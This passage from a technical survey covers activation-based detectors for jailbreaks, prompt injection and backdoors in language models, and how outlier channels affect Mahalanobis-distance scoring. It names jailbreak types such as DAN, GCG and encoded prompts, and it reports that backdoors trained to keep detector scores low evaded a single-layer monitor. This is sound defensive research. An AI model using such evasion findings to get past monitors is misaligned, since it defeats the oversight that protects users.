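Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a filter for detecting new kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and added a training objective that used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to separate jailbreaks from ordinary inputs. The detector averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer, computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the mean of each class using a shared covariance, and keeps the smaller distance.

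The test set contained 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, the detector caught 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. Its F1 score of 96.1 percent was the highest of the four methods compared.

Prompt length could affect the results. The builders limited the trusted prompts to fewer than 100 characters (roughly 25 English tokens) to match the queries that a toll-road company receives, while some of the jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play instructions that lengthen it. The first token, where GPT-2 has its massive activations, makes up at least about 4 percent of the tokens averaged for a typical trusted prompt, but only 0.2 percent for a prompt of the maximum length, 512 tokens.

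None of this shows that the detector relies on length. Fine-tuning may have changed the massive activations, and several of the attacks use Base64, a cipher or Zulu, which would look unusual at any length. Yang and colleagues did not compare the detector with one that uses prompt length alone. Running their detector on harmless prompts of the same length as the jailbreaks would show whether length matters.

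### Which layer to read

In many models, massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and disappear near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues located where they appear and disappear in several models. The table converts their block numbers into layers.

| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear in | Model cancels them in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
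| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

A detector that uses the layers before massive activations appear doesn't need to exclude any tokens because of them. But the model has processed the text through only a few layers by then, so the hidden states may not yet reflect an anomaly in the text's meaning.

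The plateau covers most of the model's layers. Massive activations stay on the same tokens and in the same channels across these layers, so one exclusion list usually works for all of them. This makes the plateau a reasonable choice for a detector that scores the last token or excludes the outlier tokens.

Near the output, the result depends on the exact layer. The third-from-last layer of Llama 2 7B still contains the massive activations, while in Qwen2.5 14B the third-from-last layer is one of those that cancel them. If the cancellation misses a value of 2,500 by even 1 percent, 25 remains, which can still be far larger than an ordinary activation.

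After the final normalization, no channel can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in a model with 4,096 channels, before the learned weights rescale it. But normalization doesn't remove an outlier, because it shrinks the other channels too. Some software applies this normalization to the last hidden state it returns but not to the earlier ones, so the builder should check which version the detector receives.

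### Subtracting adjacent layers

Instead of a hidden state, a detector can record how it changes from one layer to the next:

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell.$$

Subtracting a layer's input from its output removes nearly all of a massive activation in the plateau, where blocks change it very little. If a channel holds 2,500 before a layer and 2,503 after it, the difference is 3. Subtraction also removes nearly all of a channel's value when the channel is large on every token, as long as that value persists between layers.

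Subtraction fails at the layer where the large value appears. If the channel goes from 1 to 2,500, the difference is 2,499, so nearly the full spike remains. Subtraction fails again where the model cancels the value, which affects the last four layers in Qwen2.5 14B. It also works less well when the large values keep growing, as in several Gemma models, or rise and fall repeatedly, as in hybrid models.

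Taking differences between layers also cancels an anomaly that persists across them. If a trigger changes the hidden state at layer 10 and later layers preserve that change, only the difference at layer 10 shows it. A detector based on differences therefore has to cover many layers, unless the builder already knows where the anomaly arises.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues built such a detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which runs once on the prompt before the model writes anything.

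1. At the last token, compute the difference $\delta_\ell$ for every layer.
2. Compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each layer, $s_\ell = \lVert(\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell\rVert$, with the means and standard deviations of 200 clean examples.
3. Standardize each layer's score with its mean and standard deviation on the clean examples, which gives a vector $z$ with one entry per layer.
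4. Combine the entries into a full Mahalanobis distance, $D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)}$, where $\bar z$ is the clean mean and $\hat\Sigma$ is a Ledoit-Wolf estimate of the covariance between layers.
5. If $D$ exceeds the threshold, withhold the model's answer.

The full covariance matrix has only 28 to 48 rows, one per layer, so 200 examples are enough to estimate it with shrinkage.

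The researchers tested four models against backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For the backdoors, they fine-tuned the models to insult the user or refuse to answer when a trigger appeared. They used seven kinds of trigger, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. The jailbreaks were "do anything now" (DAN) templates, softer role-play prompts and GCG, which appends a gibberish string found by optimization. For prompt injection, they hid instructions in emails and in questions about code.

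| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoor success without LCF | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Backdoor success with LCF | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| DAN prompts flagged | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG prompts flagged | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play prompts flagged | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak flagged | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
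| False alarms in the jailbreak test | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each had one backdoor that succeeded about 77 percent of the time despite LCF. Because the backdoored behaviour also appeared on clean inputs, Min and colleagues exclude both cases from their headline averages, which fall to 4.2 and 1.3 percent. LCF flagged every injected text instruction. When malicious code was hidden in questions about code, it flagged from 43 percent of cases on Llama-3-8B to 100 percent on Qwen2.5-14B.

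The best layer depended on the threat. Jailbreaks produced their largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections mostly in the middle, and backdoors mostly in the middle or late layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version of LCF that used only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2 percent of backdoor attacks, compared with 0.9 percent for the version that used all layers. The single-layer version did slightly better on Gemma-2-9B.

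Using all layers also made evasion harder. Three backdoors trained to keep the LCF score low had attack success rates of 97.0, 98.5 and 35.0 percent against the single-layer version, and 15.5, 2.0 and 0 percent against full LCF. Stronger training pressure to keep the score low raised the third backdoor's success against full LCF to 76.5 percent.

In a check on prompt injections, the correlation between added length and score increase was negative in all eight combinations of model and setting. This is evidence against a simple length effect, but every injected prompt was longer than its clean version, so inserting harmless text of the same length would be a stronger control.

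LCF's false alarm rates exceeded the 10 percent target throughout. Its clean examples have to come from the setting where the detector will run, since general instructions did not work as clean examples for email or code. LCF was also close to chance at predicting false answers to trivia questions, with AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.580. All four models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, so LCF's performance on much larger models is unknown.

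LCF uses only the last token, subtracts adjacent layers, and divides each channel by its standard deviation. Each of these features can limit the effect of outliers, but Min and colleagues did not test outlier handling separately. Their comparison with the single-layer version changes the number of layers but keeps all three features. The results therefore support the combined design, but they don't show how much each feature contributes or whether outliers would have harmed a simpler detector on the same data.

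## Choosing a correction for outlier channels

Some outliers remain in the detector's input even after a careful choice of tokens and layer, because some channels are large on most tokens and the exclusion list misses some spikes. The remedies below change the recorded vectors, the covariance estimate or the way the detector compares vectors. For each remedy, the builder fits it on trusted data, refits the detector, and then applies the remedy unchanged to new inputs.

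### Centring and rescaling

Centring replaces $x$ with $x-\mu$. This does not change Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, which already subtract the mean. It removes the component that all examples share from cosine similarity, but a channel with a huge variance still dominates the result.

Standardization, $z_j=(x_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$, worked best of the four corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared in their word-similarity experiment. Its main weakness is that rare spikes inflate $\sigma_j$. Standardization can also magnify a channel that rounding has left almost constant, because it divides by a number close to zero. Setting a minimum for $\sigma_j$, such as one hundredth of the median standard deviation, prevents this.

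Median-based scaling resists spikes when it estimates the scale:

$$z_j=\frac{x_j-m_j}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_j}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the channel's median and $\mathrm{MAD}_j$ is the median distance of its values from $m_j$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. In the toy model with one spike per 128 tokens, the denominator for the odd channel is 1.01 instead of 88, so the detector can again pick up small shifts on ordinary tokens. But the scaled spike is about 990, which adds about 980,000 to the spiking token's squared distance. Median-based scaling therefore works only if the builder also excludes or clips the spiking tokens, or fits them separately. It also fails if more than half of a channel's values round to the same number, because $\mathrm{MAD}_j$ is then zero.

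### Clipping

Clipping replaces any value outside a chosen range by the nearest limit:

$$x_j' = \min\big(\max(x_j,\,a_j),\,b_j\big).$$

Clipping the channel to between −4 and 4 reduces the spike's contribution to the squared Euclidean distance in the toy model from 984,000 to about 16. It also reduces the channel's variance from about 7,750 to 1.1. Clipping helps exact Mahalanobis distance too because, unlike an invertible linear transformation, it changes the score. A shift of 3 on an ordinary token, which the inflated variance had hidden, now adds about 7 to the squared distance.

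The effect of clipping depends on the percentile used as the limit. In the toy model, the 99th percentile of the odd channel is about 2.8, but the 99.5th is 1,000 because 0.8 percent of the tokens spike, so clipping at the 99.5th percentile changes nothing. Percentile limits also don't help with a channel that is large on every token, since its ordinary values already span a wide range. After clipping, the detector can't distinguish normal spikes above the limit from abnormal ones.

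### Deleting channels or leading components

The builder can also drop an outlier channel from the recorded vectors. This removes one term from the Euclidean, cosine and diagonal Mahalanobis sums. For exact Mahalanobis distance, let $D_{-j}$ be the distance computed without channel $j$. Then

$$D_{\text{Mahal}}(x)^2 = D_{-j}(x)^2 + \frac{(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2}{s_j^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the value that a linear regression on the other channels predicts for channel $j$, and $s_j^2$ is the variance of the prediction error in the trusted data. Deletion thus costs the detector only the part of the channel that the others don't predict. If two channels always spike together in fixed proportion, deleting one of them loses almost nothing except the ability to notice when they come apart.

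"All-but-the-top", a method that Timkey and van Schijndel took from Mu and Viswanath (2018), deletes directions instead of channels. It subtracts the mean and then the $k$ leading principal components:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i u_i^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

Removing the top principal components can remove a group of correlated outlier channels at once, which standardization can't do. It adds little to exact Mahalanobis distance, which already divides the squared deviation along each component by that component's variance.

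It is hard to choose $k$, the number of components to remove. Mu and Viswanath suggest about $d/100$, or 41 for a model with 4,096 channels. Timkey and van Schijndel removed 7 of 768 components, but similarity scores from the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human judgements poorly. Removing a single component worked better in RoBERTa, while no value of $k$ helped much in GPT-2's last layer. In Parupudi's crowded models, removing one direction raised the average result for cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.364 and cut the advantage of other measures by 38 percent, compared with 76 percent when five directions were removed.

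Leading components can also contain the signal that identifies an anomaly. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) split the distance by component for an image classifier. Unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones mainly in the 120 components with the largest variance, so removing them would have removed most of the signal.

### The case against deletion

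*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* gives the most direct evidence that an outlier channel can be worth keeping. The researchers fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, then classified the examples using only a single threshold on the channel with the largest variance. In GPT-2 this scored 79.7 percent on average, compared with 81.9 percent for the full model. In BERT it scored 69.4 percent, compared with 83.6 percent. On one task, however, BERT's fifth-largest outlier channel came within 1 percent of the full model, while the largest fell about 22 percent short.

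So a detector that deletes GPT-2's largest outlier could lose a strong signal, but only if the remaining channels lack the same information. The experiment shows that one channel can be enough, but it doesn't show that the others lack this information, and several of them also did well on their own. Fine-tuning had also trained the models to separate exactly these classes, and the researchers used labels to set the threshold.

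Macocco and colleagues gave eight language models 50,000 passages of 100 words each. They set the outlier dimensions of the last layer to zero and measured how often the models still predicted the next word correctly.

| Model | Channels zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
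| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent words such as "the" and "in". With only its 12 outlier dimensions left, Llama-3-8B predicted 150 different tokens instead of 8,034.

These results don't show whether a detector should delete the channels, because they come from zeroing channels inside the model, which changes every later computation that uses them. Deleting a channel from the detector's copy of the activations leaves the model and its answers unchanged. A large drop in accuracy after zeroing shows that the model relies on the channel, but the channel may still be useless for detecting the anomaly. OPT-13B barely uses its outlier dimensions, yet they could help a detector. The type of anomaly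 also matters, since a channel that tracks how common the next word will be could hinder a detector of backdoors and help a detector of gibberish.

Zeroing the outlier channels inside the model is never a good way to get cleaner recordings, because it damages the model, and the statistics of the resulting hidden states would not describe the model in use.

A milder alternative to deleting the outlier channels is to leave them out of the main distance and score them separately, with their own threshold. This stops them from masking changes in the other channels, and the detector still flags changes in the outlier channels themselves.

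### Whitening

Whitening rescales the data along uncorrelated directions so that every direction has a variance of 1. With $x'=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, the squared Euclidean length is

$$\lVert x'\rVert^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Euclidean distance after whitening is the same as Mahalanobis distance, so a builder who already uses one gains nothing by adding the other. Podolskiy and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance clearly beat Euclidean distance on requests to virtual assistants, which means that whitening clearly improved the Euclidean detector in that comparison.

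Whitening has all the weaknesses of the covariance matrix it uses, including inflated variances and directions with almost no variance. Shrinkage toward the identity matrix can also fail without warning if it is applied after whitening, because the whitened trusted data already have the identity as their covariance. A builder who wants shrinkage has to apply it to the covariance used for whitening.

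### Robust covariance estimators

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator looks for the subset of trusted examples, usually a little over half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. In effect, this is the most compact majority of the data. It computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone, so a few extreme examples can't inflate them.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) tested MCD in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Their detector looked for texts in which an attacker had swapped words until a classifier gave the wrong answer. The plain version fitted a Gaussian for each class to 768-channel vectors from BERT or RoBERTa. A second version first reduced the vectors to 100 components with kernel PCA, a form of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns. The third version also used MCD. The table gives each version's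 AUROC for one attack, TextFooler.

| Classifier and data | Plain Gaussian | With kernel PCA | With kernel PCA and MCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, long film reviews | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| BERT, news | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| RoBERTa, news | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 0.798 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| RoBERTa, short film reviews | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.904 |

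Kernel PCA produced most of the gain, and MCD slightly lowered the score on news. The benefit looks larger when the false alarm rate is fixed at 10 percent. On short film reviews with RoBERTa, the share of attacks caught rose from 44.2 to 63.2 percent with kernel PCA and to 74.1 percent with MCD.

This result supports robust estimation but does not test how it handles outlier channels. The plain covariance matrices had eigenvalues as small as 10⁻¹², so shrinkage might have achieved much of the same gain. The extreme examples that MCD excluded were unusual texts, not spiking tokens. The kernel also depended on the Euclidean distance between raw vectors, which a large channel can dominate, so standardization could matter even in this detector.

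On a mix of token types, MCD would treat normal spikes as contamination and flag every token that has one, so it is better suited to data from a single token type or with one vector per text. It also needs far more examples than channels, which is why Yoo and colleagues reduced the dimension first.

### Ranks and absolute differences

A rank-based measure sorts the channels of each hidden state and compares only their order. If $r_j$ and $q_j$ are the ranks of channel $j$ in two hidden states, their Spearman correlation is

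$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j (r_j-q_j)^2}{d\,(d^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ compares channels by rank, so a spike of 1,000 and a spike of 1,000,000 both get the top rank. With $d$ channels, one channel's own term can lower $\rho$ by at most about $6/d$, which is 0.0015 for 4,096 channels. In Parupudi's crowded models, switching from cosine similarity to ranks improved the correlation with human labels by 0.053. Ranks also helped in every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often less than standardization did.

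Ranking channels within each vector fails when their means are very different, because the order then hardly changes from one text to the next. The builder should therefore standardize each channel first. Ranks also discard the size of a deviation, which may be the best evidence of an anomaly. Exact Mahalanobis distance can't be applied to ranks directly, because the ranks in a vector always add up to the same total, which makes their covariance matrix singular.

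Manhattan distance, which adds absolute differences instead of squared ones, is a compromise. It gained 0.028 in the crowded models. In the toy model it cuts the odd channel's share of the rare token's score from 99.6 to 23 percent, but a normal rare token still scores about 4,260, above the 3,675 of an ordinary token with the half-standard-deviation anomaly.

### What each remedy does to each score

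Diagonal Mahalanobis distance has no column in the table because it equals Euclidean distance after standardization. The cosine column is for similarities between individual examples.

| Remedy | Euclidean | Cosine | Exact Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | No change | Removes the shared component | No change | No change |
| Standardization | Becomes diagonal Mahalanobis | Balances the channels | No change | Keeps large channels from inflating the average variance |
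| Median-based scaling | Balances ordinary tokens, keeps spikes | Balances ordinary tokens, keeps spikes | No change | Helps with steadily large channels, less with spikes |
| Clipping | Caps spikes | Caps spikes | Caps spikes, restores sensitivity | Caps spikes, restores sensitivity |
| Deleting a channel | Removes its term | Removes its term | Removes what other channels don't predict | Also lowers the average variance |
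| All-but-the-top | Removes the largest terms | Removes dominant directions | Removes $k$ terms that average 1 each | Also lowers the average variance |
| Whitening | Becomes exact Mahalanobis | Removes scale and correlation | No change | Cancels the shrinkage |
| Robust covariance | Not used | Not used | Restores sensitivity, flags spikes | Restores sensitivity, flags spikes |
| Ranks | Orders pairs as Spearman does | Becomes Spearman after centring ranks | Covariance is singular | Can be computed |

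"No change" holds for exact arithmetic and enough data to invert the covariance matrix.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a second distance instead of altering the channels. For trusted data with several classes, they compute

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x)=D_k(x)^2-D_0(x)^2$$

and use the smallest value over all classes. $D_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $k$, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. $D_0$ is the distance to a single background Gaussian fitted to the same data without regard to class.

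The background covariance equals the shared covariance plus the covariance of the class means. If an outlier channel has the same mean in every class and doesn't correlate with the other channels, its terms in the two distances are identical, so they cancel. The terms don't cancel if the channel's mean differs between classes, as it may when the channel encodes the task.

Ren and colleagues illustrated the benefit of relative Mahalanobis distance with simulated data in which unfamiliar inputs differed from familiar ones in a single dimension and the other dimensions added only noise. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.831, while the relative version reached 1. On real models, the gain depended on fine-tuning.

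| Model and task | Pretrained: plain | Pretrained: relative | Fine-tuned: plain | Fine-tuned: relative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, assistant requests | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| BERT, DNA sequences | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 images | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning already removes most features that don't separate the classes, which would leave little to cancel. They did not examine outlier channels, so it is unclear from the table how much of the gain comes from correcting those channels.

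Many anomaly detectors are fitted to only one class of trusted data. The class fit and the background fit are then identical, so relative Mahalanobis distance is zero for every input. The builder needs a separate background, such as a broad sample of ordinary text. The outlier terms then cancel only if the outliers behave alike in the trusted data and the background.

Suppose one trusted token in 128 carries the toy model's spike, but only one background token in 512 does. For a token with the spike, the spike adds about 127 to the trusted distance and 511 to the background distance. Subtracting the second from the first gives −384, so the detector rates these rare tokens as exceptionally normal. If the frequencies are swapped, the difference is +384 and the same tokens cause false alarms.

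Subtraction can also cancel the anomaly. If the ordinary channels have the same mean and covariance in the trusted and background samples, shifting them by half a standard deviation adds 1,024 to both distances and leaves their difference unchanged. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore suits anomalies in directions where the trusted data differ from the background.

Correcting outlier channels can't help a detector if the hidden states lack the signal it needs. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores for detecting hallucinations, which are claims that the source text or the model's expected knowledge doesn't support. Across the 12 combinations of three chat models and four datasets, plain and relative Mahalanobis distance each ranked among the five worst scores in 10, and the robust method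 of Yoo and colleagues in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may look typical because the model itself produced it. In Saghir's experiments, too, toxic and hateful texts scored as more normal than harmless ones under every covariance estimate he tried.

### An order of operations

The order below is based mainly on derivation. Published comparisons support whitening, robust estimation and relative distance in some language-model detectors, but none isolates the effect of outlier channels. A search found no tests of the same detector with and without standardization, clipping, median-based scaling or channel deletion.

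1. Choose the layer and the tokens, and exclude tokens that normally spike or give them their own group. Otherwise their spikes inflate the variances that every later step uses.
2. If a channel still spikes, clip it on each token before averaging. Clipping at 4 cuts the toy spike's contribution to the average of a 20-token text from 50 to 0.2. Clipping after averaging comes too late, because the spike's contribution then already depends on text length.
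3. Build one vector per text, unless the detector scores tokens separately, and set some trusted texts aside. Compute all later statistics from these vectors, since averages over many tokens vary much less than single tokens do.
4. Standardize each channel, with a minimum for the standard deviation. This has to come before principal component analysis and shrinkage because both depend on the channels' units. A detector like *TrajGuard*, which uses both, needs it even though it ends with a Mahalanobis distance.
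5. Apply length normalization here if the detector uses it, so that one large channel can't control the norm. Then recompute the mean and covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a version that fits both to length-normalized vectors and treats new inputs the same way.
6. Reduce the dimension if there are too few examples, and estimate the covariance with shrinkage or a ridge. Saghir's detector follows this order on a small scale, standardizing nine features and then adding 0.001 to each variance.
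7. Subtract a background distance only if a suitable background sample exists. Put it through the same clipping, standardization and normalization as the trusted data, with the same constants, because otherwise even identical outliers will not cancel.
8. Set the threshold on the trusted texts set aside in step 3. Every earlier step changes the scale of the scores, so a threshold from an uncorrected detector no longer gives the intended false alarm rate.

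## Normalizing vector length, and how convolutional image models differ

Length normalization divides each vector by its Euclidean norm, keeping only its direction. Many experiments support it as a correction for Mahalanobis distance, but nearly all of them used image classifiers. In a language model with outlier channels, it can make the score worse at detecting anomalies.

### A test on 44 image models

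Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested length normalization on 44 published classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each image they recorded the feature vector, which is the set of activations that feed the classifier's last layer. They scored the image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes, as Podolskiy and colleagues did. Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its norm before both fitting and scoring. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that the method has no settings to tune.

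The anomalies came from five image collections. NINCO and SSB-hard are "near" sets, whose images resemble ImageNet's, and iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Textures are "far" sets. Averaged over all models and sets, the share of anomalies accepted as normal (FPR95) fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent, and it fell for 41 of the 44 models. Most of the collections contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes, which makes the result less clear. On NINCO, whose makers removed such images, the drop was larger, from 53.8 to 42.9 percent.

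The covariance matrix still matters after normalization. A nearest-neighbour detector that also works on normalized vectors averaged 48.9 percent, well behind Mahalanobis++.

### Why a Gaussian predicts nearly constant norms

Mahalanobis distance fits a Gaussian to the trusted data, and a Gaussian in many dimensions makes a strong prediction about norms. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each uncorrelated direction and $\mu_i$ the mean's component along it. Müller and Hein's lemma on norms then simplifies to

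$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^d(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2),\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\lVert x\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^d(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i).$$

With 1,024 channels of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of only 45, so the norm is about 32, give or take 0.7. Some channels are larger than usual and others smaller, so their effects on the total mostly cancel.

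The cancellation requires many directions with similar variance. If one of 4,096 variances is 1,000,000 and the rest are 1, the norm is roughly the magnitude of that one channel and can range from about 64 to well over 2,000. Widely varying norms therefore don't prove that the data are non-Gaussian. A fair test is to draw vectors from the fitted Gaussian and compare their norms with the real ones.

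Müller and Hein ran that test on SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 channels. The artificial norms hardly varied, while the real norms had heavy tails and averages that differed greatly between classes.

### How the norm affects the score

In SwinV2-B, images whose feature vectors had larger norms got larger distances, whether or not they were anomalies. Müller and Hein confirmed the link by multiplying the feature vectors of anomalous images by a constant. Doubling the vectors reduced FPR95 to zero. Halving them or multiplying them by zero made the detector accept every anomaly as normal.

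The detector can classify the zero vector as normal. With 1,024 channels, a typical normal image has a squared distance of about 1,024 from its class mean, and the detector raises an alarm only above that. The zero vector's squared distance from class mean $\mu_c$ is $\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. If this is below the threshold for any class, the detector classifies the zero vector and everything close to it as normal.

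Black or single-colour images produce small activations, so they fall into this region. On 17 kinds of synthetic image, most of which a person would reject at a glance, the raw detector missed more than a tenth of the images in each of 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP transformer. After length normalization, it missed no more than a tenth of any kind with any of the three models. Unfamiliar photographs, however, often have larger norms than ImageNet images, so a simple rule that treats short vectors as suspicious would miss them.

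Normalization also makes the shared covariance matrix fit the individual classes better. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variances deviate from the shared ones, and normalization reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B. With a perfect fit, false alarms would be spread over all 1,000 classes. When the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of normal images, the false alarms came from 634 classes before normalization and 728 after.

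### Architecture and training recipe

The results for individual models do not divide neatly into convolutional networks and transformers.

| Model | Type | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalized |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | transformer | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | convolutional | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | convolutional | 46.0% | 37.1% |
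| ResNet50 | convolutional | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet50, supervised contrastive training | convolutional | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | transformer | 25.7% | 28.3% |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The published figures average to a drop of 6.4 points for both the 28 transformers and 14 of the 15 convolutional networks. The convolutional average excludes the contrastive ResNet50, whose 51-point drop would skew the average.

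Within the convolutional group, the three ordinary ResNets gained only 2 points on average, while the eight ConvNeXt models and the three EfficientNets both averaged gains of about 7.6. ResNet50 improved on the near sets, from 75.5 to 65.4 percent, but got worse on the far sets, from 32.2 to 43.0 percent. ResNet101 followed the same pattern, while ResNet152 improved on the near sets and stayed almost level on the far ones. In these networks, normalization apparently discarded information about far anomalies contained in the vector length. The pattern does not hold for every ResNet, since small ones trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, benefited on average across six anomaly sets.

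Training can matter more than architecture. The contrastive ResNet50 has the same layers as the ordinary one, but it was trained to pull the feature vectors of same-class images together and push those of different classes apart. Contrastive training usually compares normalized vectors, so it leaves their original length largely unconstrained. This may explain why the detector failed almost completely without normalization.

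Four versions of the ViT-B16 transformer, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, make the same point.

| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| miil | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| orig | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% |

The augreg and augreg2 versions started from the same pretrained weights, but differences in learning rate and image augmentation during fine-tuning were enough to double the raw detector's error. The augreg model's norms were already nearly constant and did not track its scores, so normalization had little to correct. Müller and Hein don't know why this fine-tuning recipe produces such norms. For a language model, it therefore makes sense to remeasure the norms after fine-tuning, along with the means and variances.

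### Choosing how much of the length to keep

Normalization need not be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, divide each vector by a power of its norm:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta},\qquad \lVert\phi_\beta(z)\rVert=\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the vector unchanged, and $\beta=1$ fully normalizes its length. With $\beta=0.5$, norms of 10 and 20 become 3.2 and 4.5, so their ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.4. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates differences in norm, and a $\beta$ above 1 reverses their order. The researchers tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and found that the best value varied widely between models and between kinds of anomaly.

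To choose $\beta$ without examples of anomalies, they compute two properties of the normal data. One is the local dimension $m$, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. For a point whose $j$-th nearest neighbour lies at distance $r_j$, the estimate is

$$m=-\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

with $k=50$, averaged over the dataset. The other is the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that most of the variation within classes lies in a few directions.

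Across models, a low product $m\lvert s\rvert$ was associated with good detection. The researchers explain this as a trade-off. When normal data vary locally in only a few directions, the classes must be compact for the detector to work, but they can be looser when the data vary in many directions, because an anomaly then has more ways to stand out.

For each model, the selection rule computes $m\lvert s\rvert$ at every $\beta$ on held-out normal images. It then picks the turning point inside the range whose value is farthest from the average of the two endpoints.

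| Scaling | Mean FPR95, 12 models | Mean FPR95, 21 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| None ($\beta=0$) | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| Full ($\beta=1$) | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| Selected $\beta$ | 35.3% | 37.2% |

Most of the gain over 21 models comes from ordinary length normalization, and selecting $\beta$ adds less than half a point. The selected $\beta$ beat both no normalization and full normalization on 10 of the 21 models. On EVA02-L, a large transformer, it did worse than either, with an FPR95 of 40.2 percent, compared with 37.0 without normalization and 37.8 with full normalization. Selecting $\beta$ is most useful where full normalization does harm. For the large augreg transformer, full normalization raised FPR95 from 25.3 to 28.2 percent, while the selected $\beta$ kept it at 25.3.

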